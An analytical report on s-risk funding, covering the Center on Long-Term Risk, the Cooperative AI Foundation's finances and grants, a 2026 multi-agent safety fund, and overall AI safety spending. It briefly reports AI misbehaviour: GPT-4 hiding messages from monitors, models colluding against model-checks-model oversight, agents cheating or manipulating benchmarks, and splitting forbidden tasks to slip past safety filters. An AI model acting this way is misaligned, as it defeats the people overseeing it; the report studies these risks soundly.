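No AI company appears to have adopted CLR's proposals on safe Pareto improvements. In February 2026, CLR held a workshop on what to ask of the companies. The requests would be modest, such as including good explanations of the idea in training data. The workshop's outside guests recommended clarifying the theory and developing tests that catch models making unmistakable errors. CLR followed this advice in its April agenda and has since posted a short report on its first tests. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and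 reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes his plans to extend them.

CLR said in the summer that it had very few people for this work. It ran a four-week course in August to find more. Of its eight summer fellows, six studied personas and only one studied safe Pareto improvements.

Emergent misalignment, by contrast, quickly became a mainstream topic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published follow-up research. This probably didn't depend on s-risk donors. Betley works at Truthful AI, a separate research group, and CLR describes its role in the original paper as a collaboration. CLR contributed more to inoculation prompting, but Anthropic was working on it at the same time, so developers would very likely have had the technique anyway.

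S-risk money may have helped these projects indirectly. Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's experiments, received £3,200 from the CLR Fund in 2024 to work with its staff before becoming a fellow. The fund also paid for Johannes Treutlein's master's degree, and he later worked at Truthful AI. A talented computer scientist could have found other funding, but perhaps not so early or for the same questions.

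The case for crediting s-risk donors is much stronger for safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld had the idea at CLR, Baumann developed it with help from colleagues there, and all three researchers who proved the results on renegotiation were on CLR's staff. The fund also paid $15,277 so that Nathaniel Sauerberg could study the subject instead of teaching. Yudkowsky's version shows that someone else might have had the basic idea, but he regarded it as a failed patch, and other funders had little reason to pursue it.

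The theory now has a small academic following, with publications at a leading conference on multi-agent systems and new work such as *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). Its practical value depends on whether future AI systems can make binding commitments that others can verify, and whether they would discover these arrangements without help.

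## The Cooperative AI Foundation

Macroscopic Ventures' largest known commitment is the $15 million it pledged in 2021 to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on cooperative AI. The foundation's money comes almost entirely from a funder that grew out of work on s-risks, but most of its grants go to university researchers whose projects would also interest people unfamiliar with s-risks.

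### A commentary, a pledge and a board

In May 2021, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and three other researchers called in *Nature* for a science of cooperative AI. They expected AI systems to interact increasingly with each other and with people, on city streets, in financial markets and in security systems. They doubted that the necessary social skills would emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary from one co-author's university, the University of Waterloo. So they wanted AI researchers to study norms, institutions and cooperative games, with help from fields such as psychology, law and economics.

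The commentary also announced the new foundation. On an early web page, the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees, all of whom took up the role:

- Allan Dafoe, the first chair, who now works at Google DeepMind
- Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University
- Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic
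- Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of Macroscopic

Donnelly, who then chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), was the only one of the five with known ties to an s-risk charity, and the other four could outvote him. This board probably made the subject more respectable among computer scientists, but it also meant the funder could not be sure its money would go to the problems it cared about most.

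### Two statements of purpose

In its statement about the pledge, the funder described itself as a Swiss nonprofit that supports research on how to "improve the quality of life of future generations". The foundation's mission was to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all of humanity". Neither description mentioned suffering. The funder's wording could cover s-risks, since preventing misery improves people's quality of life, but it could also cover almost any other charitable aim.

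The foundation later shortened its wording to "the benefit of all". It explains the phrase by saying that some advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, so it must consider different perspectives and values. Donors who worry about animals or digital minds might welcome the removal of "humanity" for a different reason.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's legal purposes are to advance research and education and to protect public safety. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* gives war and climate change as examples of problems rooted in failed cooperation, and includes avoiding "the worst cooperation failures involving AI" in the foundation's vision. An s-risk donor could take that phrase to cover threats to create mass suffering, while a government official would more likely think of war. If s-risks were still Macroscopic's underlying motive,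 this broad language let it work with people who did not share that motive.

### Where the money comes from

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the foundation covers 2022 to 2024. The table also includes grants and reserves from the foundation's own accounts.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| Spending | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |
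| Grants, included in spending | None to institutions | £1.81 million | £1.03 million |
| Reserves at year end | £2.46 million | £2.08 million | £2.72 million |

Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, provided the Cooperative AI Foundation with £1,948,409 in 2023, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. That was 99 percent of the foundation's income. In 2024 Macroscopic provided $3.0 million (about £2.36 million), which was all but £8,165 of the foundation's income.

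The foundation doesn't publish how much of the $15 million it has received. It received £6.73 million in donations from 2022 to 2024, or about $8.4 million at $1.25 per pound. If the 2022 donations also came from Macroscopic, as seems likely, a little over half of the pledge had arrived by the end of 2024. The share may be higher, because the foundation dates its first two grants to 2021, which is missing from the register.

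The accounts also mention a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic, presumably part of the original pledge. About $3 million remained for 2025 if the four years started in 2022, or about $6 million for 2025 and 2026 if they started in 2023. Either way, the commitment ends by the end of 2026, and the foundation will then need a renewal or another large donor.

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported no related-party transactions in 2024, although Donnelly was a trustee throughout the year. CLR, by contrast, reported related-party income while Donnelly chaired it. The two charities may have interpreted the rules differently, but someone who relied on the related-party note in the foundation's accounts would miss the foundation's close connection to its funder.

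Money was not the main limit on the foundation's grants in 2024. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research, but it funded three of more than 350 applications, for a total of £657,000. At the end of the year, its reserves were about 18 times its £150,000 target, and it kept them in accounts that paid no interest. At 4 percent interest, its average cash balance would have earned about £150,000.

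The small number of awards could reflect weak applications, high standards or unclear instructions. The foundation seems to have suspected that its instructions were unclear, because it made its guidelines more specific for 2025. It also asked applicants for a short proposal first and added grants for early-career researchers.

### New trustees in 2025

Four of the five founding trustees left the board or changed roles in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March. In mid-May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, Dafoe stayed on as a trustee, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. On 6 June, Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton joined. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Nature* commentary, became a trustee later.

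Clifton was CLR's executive director until January and is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, so the funder still has a representative on the board. Clifton also wrote much of the theory of why AI systems might come into conflict.

Three of the six current trustees work for Google DeepMind or Microsoft. This could help the foundation's research reach AI companies, something CLR has found difficult. But these trustees also help choose which research to fund, since the board decides on every grant above £50,000 (the threshold was £200,000 until 2023). Some of that research could reflect badly on their employers' products.

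### What the grants pay for

The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Macroscopic also gave the university $3 million directly for the lab, which the foundation's accounts do not include. Vincent Conitzer, who developed the general theory of safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld, runs the lab. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) describes the paper's subject as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". He is especially interested in whether AI systems could avoid such tragedies because they differ from people.

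One difference is that AI systems can, in principle, read each other's code. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player who plays only once should defect, because defecting gives them more points whatever the other player does.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This rule is fragile, since changing a single comma in one program would make both defect. Conitzer lists this kind of game theory among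 the lab's research directions in a profile for the Future of Life Institute.

The foundation's later grants are more varied. The table gives five examples from lists that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2024 and 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $134,175 | A contest to build agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners |
| University of Michigan | $347,424 | Ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is |
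| University of Washington | $293,574 | How self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | Whether training data can make a model more likely to become spiteful |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 Swedish kronor (about $65,000) | Ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others |

The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams in 2023. The foundation ran another in 2024, this time for agents built on language models, and received 878 submissions from 197 participants. Only 15 did better than the best comparison agent. These numbers are good evidence that the foundation can attract researchers to the subject, but not that the winning methods would work outside a contest.

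The Michigan grant went to a project co-led by Michael Wellman, who had earlier received the CLR Fund's largest grant for research on AI bargaining. The grant to CLR itself is one of the smaller ones, but it is the most closely related to s-risks, because a spiteful AI system might cause suffering for its own sake. By comparison, Stanford University received $500,000 for research on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another, and Harvard University received $213,707 to develop AI support for humanitarian negotiators.

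The foundation is also trying to bring new people into the field. In 2024 it chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants and gave eight of them full funding. Its 2024 summer school had 46 attendees, 74 percent of whom said it had increased their motivation to work on cooperative AI.

The foundation acknowledges in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) that it is too early to judge the long-term value of most of this work. Funding a new lab or a doctoral student probably made more difference than funding an established professor with many other possible funders. The foundation considers whether a project would happen without its support, but that is hard to establish even afterwards.

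### A taxonomy of multi-agent risks

The foundation's own main publication is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led more than 40 authors, at least seven of whom had led or worked on projects the foundation funded. The paper begins with the problem that aligning each AI system with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users want incompatible things, so alignment research could succeed and still leave these risks in place.

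The three kinds of failure differ in whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as when two companies' pricing programs keep prices high.

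Hammond and colleagues then describe seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents bluff or mislead because others know less | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | A small fault spreads between connected agents | In a simulated network of up to a million agents, one malicious image could compromise them all |
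| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad traits | Some models became less cooperative over successive generations in a simulation |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a runaway loop | Automated trading worsened the 2010 crash, which erased about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they make dangerous threats | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee nuclear retaliation |
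| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Several narrow chemistry tools could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack or be attacked | Models that are safe individually can be combined to get around safeguards |

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. A third model described each road scene to them. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The result is unsurprising because the researchers had taught the models incompatible rules. It shows that two competent drivers can fail together, but not how often real vehicles would.

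Their evidence on conflict includes GovSim, a test in which language models share fish, pasture or the right to pollute. In a simplified example with invented numbers, five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully, but if each takes more, it does not.

If one agent takes 15 tonnes instead, it gains 5 tonnes at once. The lake then recovers to only 90 tonnes, so the group must catch 10 tonnes less the next month to restore it. If all five agents share that reduction equally, the one that took more gives up only 2 tonnes. Every agent has the same incentive to take more, but if each takes 20 tonnes, the lake is empty.

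Researchers tested 15 language models on GovSim, a simulation in which models share a resource, and even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. The foundation's grant to the University of Washington supports work to develop similar tests. Another experiment is closer to donors' concerns about AI conflict. Five models each played the leaders of eight countries, and all five escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available. Newer models may behave differently, and the simulated decisions had no real consequences.

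The evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. Such programs can collude without exchanging messages. If one station's software matches every price cut within minutes, its rival gains few customers by cutting prices, and the rival's software may learn to keep them high. This is the most convincing of the three cases because real customers paid the higher prices, although the margins alone don't show what the programs had learned.

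The foundation's report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" says miscoordination will probably become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and understanding one another. It doesn't say the same of conflict and collusion, because a more capable system may be better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's. This is a good reason for donors to give conflict and collusion more attention, though much of the experimental evidence comes from models that are far out of date.

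In 2024 the foundation joined the groups drafting a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The foundation says later drafts included most of its proposals on multi-agent risks.

### When cooperative skills help the wrong side

An obvious objection to the foundation's work is that skills which help agents cooperate can also help them threaten or deceive. Dafoe and his co-authors raised it in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), before the foundation existed. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a fair compromise or to find their weaknesses. An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Criminals already use reputation systems to trade with one another on hidden websites.

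If developers allowed promises and forbade threats, extortion could still succeed, because it can depend on a credible promise. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware. Suppose a hacker locks data worth 100 to its owner and demands 40 to release it. If the owner thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of getting the data back, paying is worth 30 minus 40, or −10, so the owner refuses. If the hacker can prove that payment will release the data, paying is worth 100 minus 40, or 60, so the owner pays.

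Collusion is a more direct problem for AI safety because some plans for controlling advanced AI use one model to check another's work. These plans fail if the two models cooperate against the people in charge. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that cooperative AI systems could help restrain those that seek power. This is plausible if most systems are aligned with humans, since a single rogue system would have more trouble defeating a group that can coordinate. If most are misaligned, their ability to cooperate makes them more dangerous. The benefit of cooperative AI therefore depends partly on progress in alignment.

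The foundation's answer is "differential progress". It wants to support abilities that increase welfare in a wide range of situations, and to advance these faster than abilities that are equally useful for deception or coercion. Hammond and colleagues suggest some ways to do this:

- Give AI agents unique identifiers, so that people and other agents can check their reputations.
- Keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons.
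- Limit which commitments agents can make, and let them renegotiate when circumstances change.

Reputations can also help a bully, but to become known for carrying out threats, an agent must accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment. An agent that keeps its agreements has neither problem. Reputation systems should therefore usually favour cooperation, though less reliably when one agent is too powerful for others to punish.

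Differential progress is a sensible rule but hard to apply to research on commitment. Hammond and colleagues accept that the beneficial uses generally can't be completely separated from the harmful ones. This problem is especially serious for donors who fear s-risks, because credible threats are central to CLR's account of how AI conflict could cause vast suffering. But these donors can't simply avoid the subject, because surrogate goals may also depend on an agent's ability to commit itself.

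The foundation can also argue that companies will build agents that negotiate and make commitments whether or not it funds research on them. If so, its grants add little to the danger and may help people prepare for it. This argument is stronger for work on tests and safeguards than for work that makes agents better at bargaining. The Uppsala grant is useful because a funder can't tell whether cooperative abilities are advancing faster than coercive ones without measuring both.

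## The 2026 joint fund for multi-agent safety

On June 11, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and three partners offered researchers up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting AI agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the call. In explaining their reasons, the partners cited the huge number of agents that different companies and people are starting to deploy and did not mention suffering.

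### Grants, awards and who pays

Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or other exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project. Projects could last one or two years. The deadline was August 8, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, although its launch announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, gave August 9. Companies could join a project but not lead one. At the maximum grant sizes, $10 million would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones.

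The partners planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December. They also have not published how much each is contributing. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants only that a "specific party or parties" will fund each successful project.

The split matters because nearly all of the foundation's money comes from Macroscopic Ventures, a funder with s-risk roots. Any share the foundation pays is therefore indirectly Macroscopic's money, while a grant from Schmidt Sciences brings new money into the subject. The call is worth about three times the foundation's reserves at the end of 2024, so the foundation probably can't be paying for most of it.

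Macroscopic is not a named partner. It was collaborating on another call, of about $10 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes that call.

### The four research areas

The first area is testbeds, artificial environments where researchers can watch many agents interact. A team might build a virtual marketplace in which hundreds of agents trade for weeks, each with its own budget, memory and tools. Running that many of the best models is expensive, so Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* suggests testing whether smaller models can stand in for them. ARIA is already planning a physical testbed in Britain, called the Arena. Agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products,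 according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

Work in the second area, agent networks, would examine how a group comes to behave differently from its members. One possible project would test whether agents can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no single agent's safety filter blocks it. Groups can also develop in unplanned ways. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents working on mathematics problems took on specialized roles, and some cheated.

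The third area, agent infrastructure, covers the systems that let agents identify one another, build reputations and make binding agreements. These systems are harder to build for agents than for people because agents can be copied. Suppose an agent cheats a supplier, and its owner then deletes it and starts an identical copy under a new name. In a reputation system designed for humans, the copy would have a clean record. A project could design identifiers that survive copying and test whether dishonest owners can evade them.

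The fourth is oversight and control. For example, a team might hide a few colluding agents among hundreds of honest ones, then measure how many a monitor catches when it can read only some of the messages. Schmidt Sciences also wants ways to trace a failure back to the agent that caused it, and circuit breakers that slow a network down when it becomes unstable. Discussing the recent discovery of a message board used by OpenAI agents, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own.

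### Common failures and extreme ones

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although millions of agents from different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with each other. Google DeepMind warns that this could cause a sudden flurry of economic activity and new security problems, among other things. The fund's partners argue that companies will solve some of these problems for commercial reasons and neglect others, so they ask applicants to show that the market would not pay for the work.

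The s-risk case for studying conflict holds even if there are only two agents, because one could threaten to create vast suffering and the other could refuse to give in. CLR's researchers worry about such conflict even if it is rare, because a single failure could be so bad.

This difference affects how useful a testbed is. Suppose agents make a catastrophic threat in one of every 100,000 interactions (an invented rate). A researcher who simulates 10,000 ordinary interactions has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one such threat, but would easily detect a pricing failure that occurs in one of every 100. Researchers can partly get around this by constructing dangerous situations on purpose, and Schmidt Sciences asks for methods of provoking new kinds of group failure. But researchers must first think of those situations, which is one reason CLR does so much theoretical work.

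The table compares topics that interest s-risk donors with the scope that Schmidt Sciences sets out.

| Topic | Why s-risk donors care | Treatment in the joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that bind one agent only if another makes a matching one | Some safe Pareto improvements need them | Included |
| Renegotiation and dispute resolution | They could limit the damage when bargaining fails | Included |
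| How willing agents are to cooperate or exploit others | Ruthless agents may make more threats | Included if researchers study the effects on a whole system |
| Bargaining theory based on simple games | It supports most of the results on safe Pareto improvements | Excluded unless researchers can credibly extend it to realistic agents |
| Giving a model a surrogate goal | It could make a carried-out threat harmless | Excluded if testing stops at one agent or a pair |
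| Malicious personas | They might cause suffering for its own sake | Excluded as a problem of single-agent safety |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | It could cause suffering without any conflict | Not mentioned |

The strongest overlap is in research on commitments. Schmidt Sciences wants agents to make credible promises without an outside enforcer, for example by handing a task to another agent whose code both sides can check. CLR's researchers studied a similar arrangement, in which programs read each other's code before bargaining. A team that turned that theory into a working system for realistic agents could reasonably claim to be within the fund's scope.

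Threats receive much less attention. Schmidt Sciences mentions them in a passage about the risks of delegating work, next to attacks in which one party pretends to be many. It does not ask how an agent should respond to a threat of extreme harm, or whether an agent would use suffering to pressure a rival. A researcher could propose a project on either question, but would have to show that it concerned large groups of agents.

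Much of CLR's past work would probably not qualify. The experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, for instance, tested how individual models responded to threats, rather than models within a larger system. DiGiovanni's theorems concern simplified games, so a project based on them would need a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. The partners may still value such research, since Schmidt Sciences says it left out some topics because other programmes already pursue them.

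The Cooperative AI Foundation is one of those other channels. It funds the Uppsala University project on how well AI systems can coerce others, and its 2026 doctoral fellows include Matīss Apinis, who studies whether AI systems "avoid catastrophic conflicts". The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* says he also studies acausal cooperation (cooperation without communication), which has long interested CLR. The foundation therefore still supports some work close to s-risks while joining partners with broader aims.

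### Other multi-agent programmes

ARIA has a much larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, with a budget of £49.8 million according to ARIA's request for proposals to build the Arena. That is about $62 million at $1.25 per pound, or six times the maximum for the joint call. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists up to £10 million of public money to design and build the Arena. Teams developing tools or theory can apply for £100,000 to £3 million each, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed October 31, 2026 as the next cutoff.

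Only part of this is safety research in the usual sense. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) starts from the cost of making agreements. In one example, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee to enter their street. A contract over two pence isn't worth drafting today, but agents might negotiate thousands of them at almost no cost. ARIA wants to make such deals secure and expects them to create a lot of economic value.

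Its first grants reflect this purpose. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team that embeds watermarks in robots' movements and another that studies AI models that produce checkable proofs along with their answers. These projects would help agents verify claims about one another, but they have no obvious connection to cruelty or suffering.

They could still matter to s-risk donors. ARIA is interested in agents that can read one another's code and prove they have committed to a course of action, including by changing their goals. Proof of such a change would solve the credibility problem with surrogate goals. But the same technology could also make threats more credible, so its value to these donors depends on which kinds of commitment it makes easier.

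ARIA also acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could help them collude against humans. It plans to set up an oversight board for the Arena's challenges and to delay releasing results. These measures could help ARIA catch a harmful method before it spreads, but they don't give agents a reason to make promises rather than threats.

The Foresight Institute, which helped pay for CLR's research on spite, has supported multi-agent work on a smaller scale. The institute says its earlier grants programme provided $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. One of its 2025 newsletters lists safe multi-agent scenarios as one of four categories, beside security, automated research and neurotechnology. An equal split would have given multi-agent work a little over $1 million a year, but the institute does not publish the actual split. One grant paid for tests of whether agents exchange hidden messages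 and exploit each other in negotiations, which is fairly close to CLR's interests.

In 2025 the institute began requesting specific projects instead of taking general applications. Grants in its 2026 call typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and the deadline was October 31, according to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. The institute has not announced a total. Reviews take about three months, so the first results should come in early 2027.

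The Foresight Institute wants this work mainly because it fears concentrated power. Its *II. Coordination and accountability* asks for ways to align AI systems without giving control to a single model, company or government. One suggestion is that agents agree on boundaries that none may cross, so that each party keeps a protected minimum even if they agree on nothing else. CLR's researchers also look for acceptable fallbacks when bargaining fails. They want to prevent disastrous conflict, while the Foresight Institute mainly wants a world with many centres of power to work well.

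Schmidt Sciences also supports multi-agent safety through individual fellowships. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* reports that Christian Schroeder de Witt, who studies multi-agent security, received one. He wants to establish when attacks cannot be detected by watching for unusual behaviour, and to design safeguards that work in those cases. The university did not give the size of the award.

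### Old concern or new one?

There is good evidence that ideas from s-risk research reached the new funders. Schmidt Sciences names the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report as one of three inspirations for the call, and also cites the agenda Clifton wrote at CLR and a paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld. ARIA cites the same paper and thanks Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, for his contributions. Allan Dafoe, the foundation's first chair, works at Google DeepMind.

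But a citation shows only that a funder knew of an idea, not that the idea changed its priorities. Schmidt Sciences traces the subject back to work from the 1980s, long before anyone used the term "s-risk". The other two inspirations came from Google DeepMind and ARIA, which had their own reasons to care about networks of agents. In February 2026, ARIA dropped game theory, the basis of most of CLR's work on conflict, as a core part of its research programme.

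The timing also suggests that the spread of AI agents did much to create the interest. ARIA published the first version of its plan in November 2025, and the joint call followed seven months later, when companies were already deploying agents widely. CLR had been writing about AI conflict for years without attracting money on this scale. Mainstream funders would probably have taken up multi-agent safety around this time even without s-risk donors. But s-risk money helped create an organization that was ready to work with them, which may have given commitments and conflict a larger place in the call.

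The awards will be better evidence of the funders' priorities. Funders who mainly care about deployed agents will probably choose projects on fraud, unstable markets and security. If they also share the older concern about AI conflict, at least a few grants will probably go to work on extortion or incompatible commitments, even if today's agents have caused little harm of that kind. Such grants still wouldn't show that the funders worry about suffering, since there are other reasons to fear AI conflict.

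Evidence about the funders' motives would have to come from their own reasoning, for example if reviewers preferred a project because it might prevent threats to create suffering, or from their later spending. Macroscopic's four-year commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation ends by the end of 2026. If Schmidt Sciences or Google.org then started funding the foundation's work on coercion, which falls largely outside the joint call, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared concern than their support for virtual marketplaces.

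## How much money goes to s-risk and conflict work

Philanthropists gave about $565 million to AI safety in 2025. Charities that work explicitly on s-risks received about $3 million, and the main charity for multi-agent conflict received about the same, so together they received roughly 1 percent of the total. Including everything Macroscopic Ventures gave that year would raise the share to 6 or 7 percent.

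### The figures for 2025

The latest year with totals for most of the large funders is 2025. The first two rows of the table rely partly on 2024 accounts, with pounds converted at $1.25.

| Type of work | Estimate for 2025 | Basis and source |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly on s-risks | $3.0 million | £2.27 million in donations to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), from its 2024 accounts, plus the Center for Reducing Suffering's usual budget of $125,000, from its 2025 appeal |
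| Multi-agent conflict and cooperation | $3.0 million | Macroscopic's expected payment to the Cooperative AI Foundation, from the foundation's 2024 accounts |
| All philanthropic AI safety funding | $565 million | 2025 grants by eight funders, from Manifund's 2026 bulletin, less one overlap |

To avoid counting the same money twice, the first row leaves out the CLR Fund's grants, and the second row includes Macroscopic's payment to the Cooperative AI Foundation but leaves out the grants the foundation makes with it. One of those grants gave CLR £74,344 for research on spite. Adding Macroscopic's grants to the income of both charities would count that sum three times. It may still appear in both rows, but it is too small to affect the rounded figures.

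The $566 million total is the sum of eight funders' 2025 figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a nonprofit platform for public grant proposals. One of the funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, so that money seems to be counted twice. Other duplicates are harder to find. Longview Philanthropy, which accounts for $60 million, mainly advises wealthy donors, some of whom may have reported the same grants. Manifund warns that some money may be counted under more than one funder but thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture.

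The sum also excludes the $7.08 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025, grants that funders kept private, research that AI companies paid for themselves, and government programmes such as ARIA's.

A further problem is that Coefficient Giving reports the money it commits in a year, even if it will pay a grant over several years, while the estimate for the Cooperative AI Foundation covers a single year's payment. If Macroscopic's $15 million pledge were counted as a commitment, all of it would count toward 2021 and none toward 2025.

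### What the overall total includes

Coefficient Giving gave far more than everyone else combined. The head of its AI grantmaking puts its commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). These cover technical safety research, security, and field-building (training people and supporting organizations so the field can grow).

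Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher, at $409 million. It combines $324 million from Coefficient's main AI fund with $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Total funding for 2025 would be about $500 million with Coefficient's own figure and without the Survival and Flourishing Fund's non-AI grants.

Much of this money pays for things other than preventing an AI takeover. A list of early 2025 grants by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, includes these under the heading of risks from advanced AI:

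- $5,423,018 for an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford
- $2,995,207 for the Centre for the Governance of AI
- $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips
- $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps
- $37,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to improve AI benchmarks

Coefficient counts most of its biosecurity grants separately, and they came to another $65 million in 2025. But the SecureBio grant shows that the boundary is not strict.

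Governance research could help prevent a takeover, a war or a cruel dictatorship, and a funder may value it for all three reasons. AI safety money therefore can't be divided into 1 percent for s-risks and conflict and 99 percent for preventing takeover or extinction.

### One round of grants, counted four ways

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, published most of its 2025 recommendations with the amounts. These figures show how much any estimate of funding for s-risk and conflict work depends on what one counts.

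The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommendations, including $200,000 (0.58 percent) for CLR. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Software then simulated what the evaluators would fund, and Tallinn decided how much to rely on each evaluator and made some final adjustments.

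Evaluators on a track concerned with freedom recommended $83,000 of the $200,000, and the other $117,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged the views of all twelve evaluators. The six evaluators on the fund's main track contributed none. The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant doesn't measure what a typical evaluator thought of s-risk research.

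Several other recipients work on related subjects. The table adds them one at a time.

| Recipients counted | Total | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| CLR | $200,000 | 0.6% |
| Also Modeling Cooperation, a research group | $266,000 | 0.8% |
| Also the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $972,000 | 2.8% |
| Also Compassion in Machine Learning | $1,055,000 | 3.1% |

The broadest count is five times the narrowest, mostly because of one $706,000 grant to the complex systems group. All four grants were for general support, so the recipients could decide how to spend the money. Finding out how much went to conflict between AI systems would require looking at each group's projects.

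The choice of total used to calculate CLR's share matters less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the EA Forum, sorts recipients by their recent work and estimates that about $29.4 million of the round went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. CLR's share of the AI money alone would be 0.7 percent.

Classifying grants by funder instead of by recipient can put grants to the same organization in different categories. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $572,000 grant from Tallinn to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Macroscopic has also supported. If all of Macroscopic's money counts as s-risk funding, its grant to the institute counts and Tallinn's does not, even though both could pay for the same researchers.

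### A low and a high estimate

This problem is much larger for Macroscopic as a whole, which gave $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's page on the funder. That was nearly as much as the entire Survival and Flourishing Fund round and a little over 5 percent of all AI safety funding. There is no published breakdown by purpose.

The low estimate includes only the specialist charities in the first table, which received about $6 million. That is 1.1 percent of $565 million or 1.2 percent of $500 million. Half of the $6 million went to work explicitly on s-risks.

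The high estimate starts with all $30 million from Macroscopic, which already includes its payment to the Cooperative AI Foundation. It then adds:

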